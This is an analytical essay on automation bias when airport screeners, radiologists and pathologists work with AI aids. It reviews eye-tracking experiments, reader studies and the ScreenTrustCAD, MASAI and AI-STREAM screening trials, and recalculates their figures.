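European rules leave more to the screener when software marks knives and guns than when it marks explosives. The European Commission requires screeners to resolve knife and gun alarms to their own satisfaction, but does not automatically require a second check by another method. Screeners could therefore discount correct marks on knives as they discounted correct explosives alarms. The problem may be smaller, because passengers presumably forget a pocket knife in their bag far more often than they carry a bomb, so a larger share of the marks should be correct. Knives and guns are also easier to confirm than explosives that are hard to recognize.

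The same regulation allows software to analyse CT images in place of a screener. Smiths Detection (2026) advertises "alarm-only viewing", in which staff skip the routine review and look only at bags with an alarm. Without that review, screeners cannot make omission errors at the monitor, but they also cannot catch what the software misses. In the 2022 experiment, when an explosive triggered no alarm, screeners still found it 40% of the time on the easier images and 18% on the harder ones. In 2025, with more recognisable explosives, they found at least 60%. Airports would give up this safeguard for faster queues. The size of the loss depends on how often the new software misses something that a person would have seen, and results with the older simulated aids cannot show this.

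None of the experiments with screeners described here recorded eye movements, so they cannot show whether the misses were search, recognition or decision errors. In a later experiment, in 2025, CASRA tracked screeners' eyes while they searched bags with and without AI marks on knives and guns, measuring among other things how long they looked at the threats. In July 2026, CASRA was still promising on its website to share the findings once the analysis was complete.

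## Wrong AI suggestions on mammograms: what eyes and decisions show

AI for reading mammograms has improved greatly since the CAD software of the 1990s and 2000s. *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, notes that AI has performed as well as radiologists in multiple studies. Radiologists therefore have better reason to trust its suggestions than they had to trust CAD marks, but they may be less prepared for its mistakes. Several experiments have tested how radiologists respond to wrong suggestions, and some also recorded their eye movements.

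### Following a wrong category

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for describing breast images. For each one, the radiologists saw a suggested category from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category.

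| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was correct, but more experienced radiologists were somewhat less likely to be misled when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which in a clinic could lead to needless tests.

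Someone who copied every AI suggestion in the second set would have been right on 28 of the 40 mammograms, or 70%. If the percentages in the table apply to that set, inexperienced radiologists were right on about 62% and very experienced ones on about 71%. The inexperienced group therefore did worse than the AI, because they followed most of its wrong suggestions and also rejected a fifth of its correct ones.

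The experiment compared correct suggestions with wrong ones but did not compare reading with and without AI. The 12 mammograms may have been harder to rate than the others, but that could hardly explain a drop from 80% to 20%. A wrong category also does not necessarily mean a missed cancer. Gommers (2026) explains in the doctoral thesis *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation* that Dutch screening recalls women in both category 4 (suspicious) and category 5 (highly suggestive of cancer), so confusing the two categories would not change who is recalled.

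In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) points out that the simulated system was wrong far more often than AI in clinical use and that no patient depended on the answers. The experiment shows that radiologists can be misled, but not how often this happens at work.

In a later experiment, Filippo Pesapane and colleagues at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan made the errors harder to notice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that six radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers secretly moved 30% of a real AI's recommendations by one category. Radiologists followed the altered advice in 65 of 180 cases (36%) when they saw it first. When they gave their own answer before seeing it, they switched from a correct answer to the altered advice in 61 of 180 (34%).

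Pesapane and colleagues suggest that a safer workflow may require radiologists to read each image unaided first, but their own results give little support for this. The 36% could include radiologists who would have chosen the wrong category anyway, whereas the 34% includes only those who had been right and changed their minds. An unaided first answer records the radiologist's own opinion, but in this experiment it did not stop some radiologists from abandoning it.

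In a final round, the AI also displayed heatmaps, coloured overlays showing which parts of the image had influenced its recommendation. Radiologists then followed the altered advice about half as often, in 17–18% of cases, perhaps because they noticed that the coloured area did not match the recommendation. But every radiologist had already read the same mammograms twice, so practice may account for part of the improvement.

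Neither experiment shows whether radiologists stopped looking for themselves or looked and then deferred to the AI. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked trainee radiologists why they had changed a rating after seeing the AI's output. Their answers were split fairly evenly between having overlooked a finding, trusting the AI more than their own first judgement, and other or unclear reasons. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason. These answers suggest that AI affects both search and judgement, but people are poor at remembering where they looked.

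### Ten British readers and a real AI

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, recorded the eye movements of ten readers from the British screening programme as they worked with a commercial AI. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases without AI, then read the same cases with it six weeks later. The AI marked any region it scored 10 or more on a scale from 0 to 100.

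The researchers deliberately included many AI errors in the set. The AI had correctly marked 26 cancers and missed 14. It had put false marks on 14 healthy cases and correctly left 6 unmarked. The table shows the median results for the missed cancers and the falsely marked healthy cases.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers the AI missed: share that readers found | 71% | 39% |
| Same cases: fixations per second | 0.47 | 0.44 |
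| Healthy cases with false marks: share that readers correctly cleared | 21% | 39% |
| Same cases: length of a fixation | 0.56 s | 0.54 s |

Of the 14 cancers the AI missed, the median reader found 10 without the AI but only five or six with it. The additional misses are omission errors.

Surprisingly, readers cleared more of the healthy women whose mammograms had false marks when they could see the marks. Even with the AI, though, they would have recalled about 60% of these women. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) is therefore too generous in concluding that radiologists handled false marks well and maintained good specificity.

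One likely reason for the improvement is that the marks came with scores. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy case in which the AI displayed three marks with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers had marked something suspicious there without the AI, and only two did so with it. A reader already worried about a spot may have taken a score of 35 out of 100 as evidence against cancer, even though the researchers counted such a mark as a false alert.

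### How much the eye movements explain

Taib and colleagues concluded that readers searched less when the AI failed to mark the cancer, and that this led to the misses. Pesapane went further in an opinion article, *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, writing that the eye-tracking data "explained the mechanism". He says readers fixated less often and dwelled for less time on cases with cancer. AuntMinnie also reports shorter fixations for the missed cancers. But Taib and colleagues reported shorter fixations on healthy cases with false marks. For the missed cancers, they reported only a drop from 0.47 to 0.44 fixations per second.

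The fixation rate fell by about 6%, while the share of cancers found fell by almost half. Median reading times ranged from 25 seconds for cases without marks to 34 seconds for cases with four or more, and over 30 seconds the lower rate means about one fewer fixation. The rates are far below the usual three or four fixations per second, so the researchers probably counted only some fixations, such as those on particular parts of the image.

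A small average change could still matter if the lost fixation was the one on the cancer. But a rate for the whole case doesn't show whether that happened, so we can't tell from it whether the misses were search, recognition or decision errors.

The drop could also be a result of missing the cancers. Readers had to mark any region that led them to recall a woman, and they normally look at a region while examining and marking it. If they marked fewer cancers in the second round, they would have had fewer reasons to pause. This could also explain the shorter fixations on healthy cases, where they recalled fewer women too. The recordings alone do not show whether the change in gaze or the fall in recalls came first.

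Hall quotes the researchers as saying that gaze changed only when the AI was wrong. This does not clearly support their explanation, because readers did not know when the AI was wrong. If they searched less because there was no mark, they should also have searched less on healthy cases without marks. The experiment included only six such cases, so it could easily have missed this change.

The drop in fixations could also be due to chance. Its p-value was 0.03, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise about 3% of the time if the AI had no effect. But with two gaze measures and four kinds of case, there were at least eight possible comparisons. If they were independent and the AI had no effect, the chance that at least one would reach that level was about 22%. The evidence for shorter fixations on false marks is stronger, with a p-value of 0.001, but a difference of 20 milliseconds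 is hard to interpret.

### Were readers simply more reluctant to recall?

Readers recalled fewer women in both groups of cases, which is what one would expect if they demanded more evidence in the second round. Signal detection theory gives a rough idea of how much this could explain. Recalls of healthy women with false marks fell from 79% to 61%. If the readers' ability was unchanged, their criterion must have risen by:

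z(0.79) − z(0.61) ≈ 0.81 − 0.28 = 0.53

The same rise would reduce the share of missed cancers that they found:

z(0.71) − 0.53 ≈ 0.55 − 0.53 = 0.02, which corresponds to about 51%

Greater reluctance to recall women could therefore account for about 20 of the 32 percentage points by which sensitivity fell. The remaining 12 points amount to fewer than two cancers per reader. This calculation treats medians as if they came from a single reader and ignores the influence of the marks. If false marks made readers more willing to recall healthy women, the underlying reluctance was greater than 0.53 and could explain more of the loss. If low scores reassured readers, the reluctance was smaller and would explain less.

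Even if reluctance explains the result, the AI may have caused that reluctance. Readers may have become more cautious because the AI's low scores or lack of alerts reassured them, which would be automation bias acting on the decision. They could also have become more cautious simply because they were reading the set for the second time. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because readers always used the AI on the second reading. Having half of the readers start with the AI would have helped, as would including a group that read the cases twice without it.

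The fall from 71% to 39% is still large, and a second reading alone seems unlikely to cause so many extra misses. The AI probably made readers less likely to report the cancers it missed, though the effect was likely smaller than 32 points and the eye movements do not show what caused it.

### A better result with a better AI

In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Jessie Gommers and colleagues had twelve Dutch radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer, with and without a different commercial AI. The radiologists' area under the curve (AUC), the probability of rating a case with cancer as more suspicious than one without, rose from 0.93 without the AI to 0.97 with it.

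Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2% and specificity from 89.0% to 91.1%, although neither change was statistically significant. A general reluctance to recall patients would have lowered sensitivity, so it cannot explain this pattern.

With the AI, radiologists looked at less of the breast and spent longer on the lesions (the abnormal areas), 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4. They did not look at the lesions any sooner, possibly because the AI showed a risk category for the whole case but marked regions only when they clicked a button. Hall (2025), in *Mammography Study*, quotes the researchers as explaining that radiologists probably began with their usual search and turned to the marked regions after clicking.

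The researchers also sorted the missed cancers into search, recognition and decision errors, and found no significant change in any of the three. But radiologists missed 165 cancers in 900 readings without the AI and 115 with it. If the AI reduced all three kinds of error by about the same proportion, each kind would still make up the same share of the misses. A moderate change could also have gone unnoticed because each radiologist missed so few cancers.

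In an editorial about the study, Jeremy Wolfe pointed out that the AI alone did better than the radiologists using it. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* quotes him as writing that the radiologists "could have had more faith in this AI in this situation". They seem to have given good advice too little weight, even though it changed where they looked. In the coloured-dot experiments, people with a good aid also performed worse than the aid alone.

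### How the choice of cases reconciles the results

The British and Dutch results are compatible if AI helps readers find the cancers it marks but makes them miss more of the cancers it leaves unmarked. The average effect then depends on how many cancers of each kind the researchers include. In the British test, the AI missed 14 of 40 cancers, or 35%. The Dutch AI must have missed a much smaller share, since it performed better than radiologists who found more than 80%.

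The table illustrates this by assuming that readers find 10 percentage points more of the cancers the software marks and 32 points fewer of those it misses. The 32-point loss comes from the British experiment, but the 10-point gain is invented.

| Share of cancers the AI misses | Change in overall sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 35%, as in the British test | −5 points |
| 24% | 0 |
| 10% | +6 points |
| 5% | +8 points |

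With an AI that missed a tenth of the cancers, overall sensitivity would rise about as much as in the Dutch experiment, even if readers did as badly on the missed cancers as in the British experiment. The Dutch averages therefore show that narrower coverage did little harm overall when the AI was usually right, but not that it is safe. The two experiments also used different software and displays, so the choice of cases may not explain the whole difference.

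The choice of cases also affects whether relying on the AI is sensible. In the British set, 26 of the 40 cases with a correct or false mark (65%) contained a cancer. If the AI put no marks elsewhere on the mammograms whose cancers it missed, then 14 of the 20 cases without marks (70%) also contained one, so a missing mark was no reassurance. In ordinary screening, where cancer is rare and AI finds most cancers, a missing mark is very good evidence that a woman does not have breast cancer. The readers may have brought the reasonable habit of trusting a missing mark into a test designed to make that habit fail, as earlier British readers did when Alberdi and colleagues gave them an unusually difficult set.

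In both sets, half or more of the women had cancer, which is also unlike screening. Wolfe points out that about 0.4% of women screened in North America have it, and that even if software removed half of the exams as normal, the share would only double to 0.8%. Because people miss more targets when targets are rare, he recommends testing the AI on an ordinary screening population.

### Readers who copy and readers who do not

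The average result also hides differences between readers, as a small experiment with chest X-rays shows. In *Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display*, three radiologists read 180 images with boxes that they believed came from an AI, then read them again without boxes at least two weeks later. The British test used the opposite order. The boxes correctly marked 96 of 120 nodules.

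The aid showed no box on 12 images that had a nodule. One radiologist found 8 of these nodules without the aid and only 2 with it. The other two found slightly more with it, improving from 7 to 8 and from 5 to 7. The radiologist who found fewer also accepted 99% of the correct boxes. Of 12 healthy images on which the aid showed a false box, this radiologist cleared 7 without the aid but only 2 with it. This radiologist came close to copying the aid, and practice cannot easily explain these results.

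On images with a correctly marked nodule, the boxes made radiologists cover about 10 percentage points more of the lungs and take about five seconds longer. In the Dutch experiment, by contrast, coverage was narrower. The radiologist who nearly copied the aid also looked at more of the lungs with it, but spent only about five seconds on each image, compared with more than 13 for the others. Coverage on images where the aid is right is therefore weak evidence of what a reader will do when it is wrong.

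### Judgements that wrong advice overturned

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) examined how AI affects judgement in a pathology task that needs little searching. In the experiment, 28 pathology experts estimated what percentage of the cells in an image of tissue were tumour cells. Each expert judged 20 images alone and judged them again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. For half of the images, they had only ten seconds.

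The AI reduced the average error of the estimates from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. But some genetic tests require at least 25% tumour cells, so it also matters whether an estimate falls on the correct side of that threshold. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, experts switched to the AI's side of the threshold. They corrected an earlier mistake in 29 of these and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in 38.

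Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of about 7% (38 of 560). The 560 include many cases in which automation bias was impossible because the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong, so the rate among the remaining cases must be higher. However, the experts might have changed some answers even without advice, since two estimates of the same image often differ. No group repeated the task without AI, so how often this happened is unknown.

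The researchers also measured anchoring, the tendency of a judgement to stay close to a number that a person has seen. They modelled each final estimate as a weighted combination:

final estimate ≈ 0.55 × own first estimate + 0.44 × AI's estimate

An expert who first estimated 20%, then saw an AI estimate of 40%, would end up at about 29%, crossing the 25% line without fully accepting the AI's answer. Small adjustments like this can cause errors even in people who believe they are merely considering the AI's estimate.

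Giving the AI nearly half the weight is not necessarily a bias, because averaging is the best way to combine two independent estimates that are equally accurate. The figure of 0.44 may also exaggerate the AI's influence, since a second look without advice would sometimes move an expert closer to the truth, and so closer to an accurate AI. But the experts also moved towards the AI when its estimates were poor, though less strongly.

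The weight experts gave the AI rose from 0.41 to 0.48 under time pressure. Experts gave up a correct judgement 19 times each with and without the time limit, but their mistaken estimates were further from the truth when time was short (28 points versus 19). More experienced experts relied on the AI less, as the more experienced radiologists had.

### Thresholds, updates and training

Taib and colleagues recommend setting AI thresholds to avoid missed cancers, because readers may dismiss false marks anyway. They also advise against adding more marks, because readers took longer on cases that had many. These aims conflict, because lowering the threshold on the same software produces more marks. The threshold in their experiment was already low, at 10 out of 100. Changing it can only reduce one problem by making the other worse, though a better algorithm could reduce both.

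Two editorials accompanied the full results in the journal *Radiology* in July 2026. In one, Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna warned that radiologists who are used to a good AI might not notice if a software update or a change to the X-ray machine makes it worse. She recommended that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of local cases, and that teachers take particular care with radiologists who train using AI. In the other, Nooshin Abbasi and Catherine Giess called for evaluations of the radiologist and the AI together, in different clinics and as readers gain experience. The British readers had used AI very little before the test, so they had had little chance to learn which cancers it tends to miss.

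## Screening programmes in Sweden and South Korea: AI flags in real decisions

In laboratory tests, researchers choose how often the AI is wrong, but screening programmes cannot, and they rarely find out which of the alerts they dismissed were correct. Some of the best evidence on how radiologists handle these alerts comes from ScreenTrustCAD, a trial that a Stockholm hospital ran from April 2021 to June 2022.

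Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's output or each other's opinion, and the AI analysed the same images separately. If any of the three flagged a mammogram as suspicious, a panel of two radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. The panel could see the AI's score for the mammogram and an outline around each suspicious spot.

Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) reported the main results for 55,581 women in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*. Flags from the two radiologists led to 250 cancer diagnoses, and flags from the AI alone led to another 19. The AI had outlined the cancer's location in all 19 cases. One radiologist and the AI would together have found 261 cancers, with 4% fewer recalls than two radiologists.

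The radiologists did not see the AI's marks during their first search, so the marks could not have narrowed it. At most, the radiologists might have searched less carefully because they knew the AI would check the same images. The trial is therefore mainly useful for studying how people respond to an AI's alerts.

### How the panel treated each kind of flag

In March 2025, Karin Dembrower and colleagues published a further analysis in the journal *Radiology*, covering 54,991 women from the trial. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* gives the counts for the main comparison. The AI alone flagged 1,886 mammograms. The panel recalled 86 of the women flagged this way, 19 of whom had cancer. One radiologist alone flagged 1,858 mammograms, from which the panel recalled 263 women, 9 of whom had cancer.

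The table adds the other combinations, using percentages from AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* The last column is the product of the two before it, so for flags from the AI alone it is 4.6% × 22% ≈ 1.0%.

| Who flagged the mammogram | Women recalled | Cancer among those recalled | Cancers found per flagged mammogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 1.0% |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 0.5% |
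| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 9.7% |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| All three | 82.6% | 34.2% | 28% |

The panel was three times as likely to recall a woman after a flag from one radiologist as after a flag from the AI, yet the AI's flags led to the detection of twice as many cancers. Dembrower and colleagues concluded that radiologists rely on an AI differently than on a colleague. If women recalled after an AI flag had cancer far more often than those recalled after a radiologist's flag, the panel seems to have required more evidence before acting on the AI's flags.

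The same pattern appears where two of the three readers flagged a woman. The panel recalled more women flagged by both radiologists than women flagged by the AI and one radiologist, although cancer was ten times as common among those recalled in the second group.

The difference in cancers found per flag is less certain than the difference in recalls. It is based on 28 cancers, and if both kinds of flag were equally likely to find cancer, a split at least as uneven as 19 to 9 would occur about 9% of the time. Among recalled women, 13% of those flagged by the AI and about 3% of those flagged by one radiologist had invasive cancer, which has spread into surrounding tissue. That is roughly 11 and 8 cancers respectively, from nearly equal numbers of flags.

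### The next woman the panel might have recalled

A high average yield does not prove that the panel required stronger evidence to recall women flagged by the AI. Suppose it recalled every woman whose chance of cancer seemed to be above 2%, regardless of who flagged her. Suppose also that 86 of the women flagged by the AI had a 22% chance of cancer and the other 1,800 had almost none, while 263 of those flagged by radiologists had a 3.4% chance and the rest had almost none. The panel would then produce the Stockholm figures while applying the same standard to both kinds of flag.

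Researchers would need to know how often cancer was present in the cases the panel narrowly dismissed to tell whether it set a higher bar for the AI's flags. The average yield is a poor guide to that rate. If the panel had recalled 14.2% of the women flagged only by the AI, it would have recalled about 181 more women. Even if none of them had cancer, the yield for the AI's flags would have been 19 in 267, or 7%. That is still twice the yield for one radiologist's flags, so the same comparison would have suggested a bias against the AI even though the extra recalls had found no cancer.

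However, it would have taken only about six cancers among those 181 women to make the additional recalls as productive as the panel's recalls for a single radiologist's flags. A few undetected cancers could therefore show that the panel was too strict.

A German trial gives a rough idea of what more recalls might have found. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, also had two radiologists and an AI read each mammogram separately, and a panel that could see the AI's results decided whether to recall the woman. Subtracting the results for two radiologists from those for all three readers leaves 861 mammograms that only the AI had flagged. The panel recalled 149 of the women and found 10 cancers.

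| Per 1,000 flags from the AI alone | Stockholm | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 46 | 173 |
| Cancers found | 10 | 12 |

The German panel recalled nearly four times as many women per flag but found only slightly more cancers. Taken at face value, the 127 additional recalls had a yield of about 1%, lower than the 3.4% for a single radiologist's flags in Stockholm. This weakens the case that the Stockholm panel was too strict. But the trials used different software, and the German AI flagged more women on its own (5.6% versus 3.4%), so it may have raised more weak flags. Ten cancers are also too few for a precise estimate.

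Results broken down by AI score would help show whether the panel dismissed women it should have recalled. AuntMinnie's *AI-CAD could improve breast cancer detection* describes an analysis of Korean screening data that divided mammograms into nine groups by AI score and calculated how often recalls found cancer in each. In Stockholm, the AI flagged any mammogram that scored at least 53.4. If well over 3.4% of the recalled women with scores just above that level had cancer, the panel probably dismissed others it should have recalled. One published example scored only 54, and that woman had a 6 mm invasive cancer.

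### Why the panel might dismiss the AI's flags

Dembrower and colleagues acknowledged that the AI may respond to signs that are less obvious to radiologists. The trial's design partly explains this, because two radiologists had already cleared every mammogram that only the AI flagged, which selected for cases that are hard for people to see. When one radiologist flagged a mammogram, at least one person had seen something suspicious, and two more with similar training might well agree.

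The German results support this explanation. Lehnen and colleagues studied cancers that appear as architectural distortion, in which breast tissue looks pulled out of shape. The AI detected 33 of 36 such cancers, and the average radiologist detected 24. For invasive lobular cancers, the AI detected 13 of 14 and the average radiologist 7.

In their 2023 paper, Dembrower and colleagues suggested that the panel was also "nudged towards a negative decision" because it knew that two colleagues had found nothing suspicious. After a flag from a single radiologist, only one colleague had disagreed. The panel may therefore have been giving weight to the colleagues' opinions without particularly distrusting the AI. Researchers could test this by hiding from the panel who had raised each flag.

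A cancer can be hard to see and the panel can also discount the AI's flag. A panel that sees nothing inside the outline still has to decide how much weight to give the AI, just as an airport screener does when she cannot recognise the object inside a frame. In Stockholm, the panel found cancer after 0.5% of the flags raised by one radiologist alone, about the same as the rate among all the women screened. It found cancer after a larger share of the AI's flags, even though it followed up very few of them, so the AI's flags seem to have deserved at least as much attention as the radiologist's. But the panel could also consider earlier mammograms and the woman's medical history, and a spot that has not changed for years can be a good reason to overrule a high AI score.

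### Looking for cancers in the dismissed cases

Interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, could indicate how many cancers the panel missed by dismissing flags. In Stockholm, the panel cleared about 1,800 women flagged only by the AI and about 1,600 flagged only by one radiologist. If interval cancers were much more common in the first group, that would be good evidence that the panel had been less willing to recall women on the AI's flag alone than on a radiologist's. If they were equally rare in both groups, the high yield among recalled women would more likely mean that the panel had chosen well which women to recall.

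Dembrower and colleagues planned to follow the women for 23 months, a period that ended in 2024. They do not appear to have published the results as of early December 2026.

Data on interval cancers would not fully show whether radiologists discounted the AI's flag or could not see the cancer, because some interval cancers are invisible at screening even in hindsight. Radiologists would also have to re-examine the outlined spots, without knowing who later developed cancer, and judge whether anything looked suspicious. Researchers would also want the results of the next screening, because some slow-growing cancers take longer than two years to come to light.

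Experience in Switzerland, where the panels had no AI, suggests that a follow-up would find some interval cancers. According to *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, panels in one programme had discussed 26.1% of the women who later had an interval cancer, although they usually discuss about 10% of all cases. They had sent about half of those women for further tests, which found no cancer, and cleared the others.

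A newer Swedish trial examined women whose mammograms radiologists had read as normal but whom an AI rated as high risk. Some of them had an MRI scan, which detects more tumours than a mammogram but costs too much to offer everyone. Hall (2026) reports in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* that the rate of "early detection failure" among women who had the scan was less than a fifth of the rate among comparable women who didn't. An AI can therefore identify women for whom a normal mammogram is less reassuring than usual. But MRI can reveal tumours that nobody could have seen on the mammogram, so the result doesn't show that the Stockholm panel should have acted on more flags.

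### Fewer missed cancers in MASAI?

Another Swedish trial, MASAI, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. It compared the two screening processes as a whole, so its results do not depend on guessing what a panel overlooked. In the AI group, a risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and the radiologists could see the AI's marks. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

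*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *Lancet*, 2026) reported the final results. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was the same in both groups. Radiologists in the AI group had 44% less reading to do.

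ecancer describes the result as a 12% reduction in later diagnoses, but it could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval in epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026) runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial gives good evidence that AI-supported screening was not much worse, and weaker evidence that it prevented interval cancers. Large and aggressive interval cancers were also less common in the AI group, which is encouraging.

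The rise in sensitivity is easy to misread too. In this trial, sensitivity is the share of all known cancers that screening detected:

sensitivity = screen-detected cancers / (screen-detected cancers + interval cancers)

With AI, there were 82 interval cancers, or 19.5% of the total, so screening must have detected about 338. Without AI, there were 93, or 26.2% of the total, so screening must have detected about 262. Screening with AI found about 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer interval cancers appeared in the following two years. Most of the additional cancers would probably have come to light later than that, or perhaps never, though finding a cancer early can still save a life.

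MASAI also cannot show how radiologists treated the AI's output. When a woman in the AI group had an interval cancer, the AI might have given her a low score, which left only one radiologist to read her mammogram. The low score might have reassured the radiologist, or the radiologist might have dismissed a correct mark. The cancer might also have been invisible on the mammogram. The interval cancer count would be the same in each case, but a programme would need a different remedy for each.

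### One radiologist, two recorded decisions

In South Korea, a single radiologist normally reads each screening mammogram, so no colleague can catch her mistakes. Chang, Ryu and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer screening in mammography (AI-STREAM)*, studied 24,543 women at six hospitals. A breast specialist with more than ten years' experience read each mammogram alone and recorded a decision she could not change. She then saw the AI's score and marks and recorded a second decision. General radiologists later read the same mammograms in the same way, but their decisions did not affect the women's care.

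| Reader | Cancers found | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Breast specialists alone | 123 | 1,100 |
| Breast specialists with AI | 140 | 1,113 |
| General radiologists alone | 95 | 1,548 |
| General radiologists with AI | 120 | 1,690 |
| AI alone | 128 | 1,535 |

With AI, the specialists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 mammograms instead of 5.01, with almost no change in recalls. Finding 17 more cancers required at least 17 new recalls, but the total rose by only 13, so the specialists must also have withdrawn at least four earlier ones.

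Withdrawing a recall spares a healthy woman needless tests, but it is an error if she has cancer. The study could hardly detect such errors, because doctors confirmed cancers by testing the women whom the specialists had recalled. The specialists had found all 140 cancers in the results with the AI's help. A cancer that they first suspected and then dismissed because of a low AI score might be found only later. Chang and colleagues expect to report interval cancers after 2026.

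The specialists must also have dismissed at least 434 of the AI's alerts, because it flagged 1,535 women and they recalled only 1,113, including at least 12 whose cancers it had missed. Most of the dismissed alerts were presumably false, but the study cannot show how many were correct.

The results for the general radiologists are more revealing, because the researchers already knew about the 140 cancers. The radiologists found 120 with AI, while the AI alone found 128, so they must have dismissed correct alerts on at least eight cancers. A general reluctance to recall women does not explain this, since they recalled more women than the AI did. As in the laboratory studies of people working with a good aid, they did better with the AI than without it, but worse than the AI alone.

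In Germany, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, found that screening detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. The radiologists chose when to use AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. In the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, AuntMinnie reports that Ambinder and colleagues found no significant benefit when they compared AI-supported screening in 2024 and 2025 with earlier screening without AI.

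### How a programme can gain while its readers make both errors

Suppose a radiologist screens a group of women that includes 100 with cancer. She would find 70 of the cancers alone. The AI flags 80 of the 100, including 60 she would have found anyway. She accepts half of the other 20 correct flags and dismisses the rest. She has also come to trust the AI when it flags nothing, so she misses three of the ten unflagged cancers she would have found alone.

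| Cancers | Found alone | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 80 that the AI flags | 60 | 70 |
| 20 that the AI does not flag | 10 | 7 |
| All 100 | 70 | 77 |

A trial would show a 10% increase in cancers found, from 70 to 77, even though the radiologist ignored ten of the 20 correct flags and made three omission errors. If she had accepted every correct flag and searched the other images as well as before, she would have found 90. The two totals alone cannot distinguish her from a radiologist who makes no omission errors but accepts only seven of the correct flags.

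A reader test on real mammograms found a similar mix of gains and losses. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. With AI support, specificity rose from 67% to 85%, but sensitivity fell from 84% to 78%. Their d′ rose from about 1.4 to 1.8, so they separated cancers from healthy cases better, but their criterion also rose and they flagged 23 fewer cancers. Some of the additional misses may be omission errors like those the British readers made when their AI missed a cancer.

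Eye tracking could show whether members of the Stockholm panel studied an outlined spot before clearing the woman or only glanced at it, but none of these trials reported eye movements.

Programmes could learn a good deal without eye trackers by keeping the AI's marks and each reader's decision for every woman, then comparing them with later diagnoses. They would have to compare locations as well as scores. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* examined three-dimensional breast X-rays from the earlier screening for 46 interval cancers. The AI had marked the right place in 16 cases and the wrong place in 11. Anyone who compared only scores with diagnoses might count all 27 as detected by the AI.
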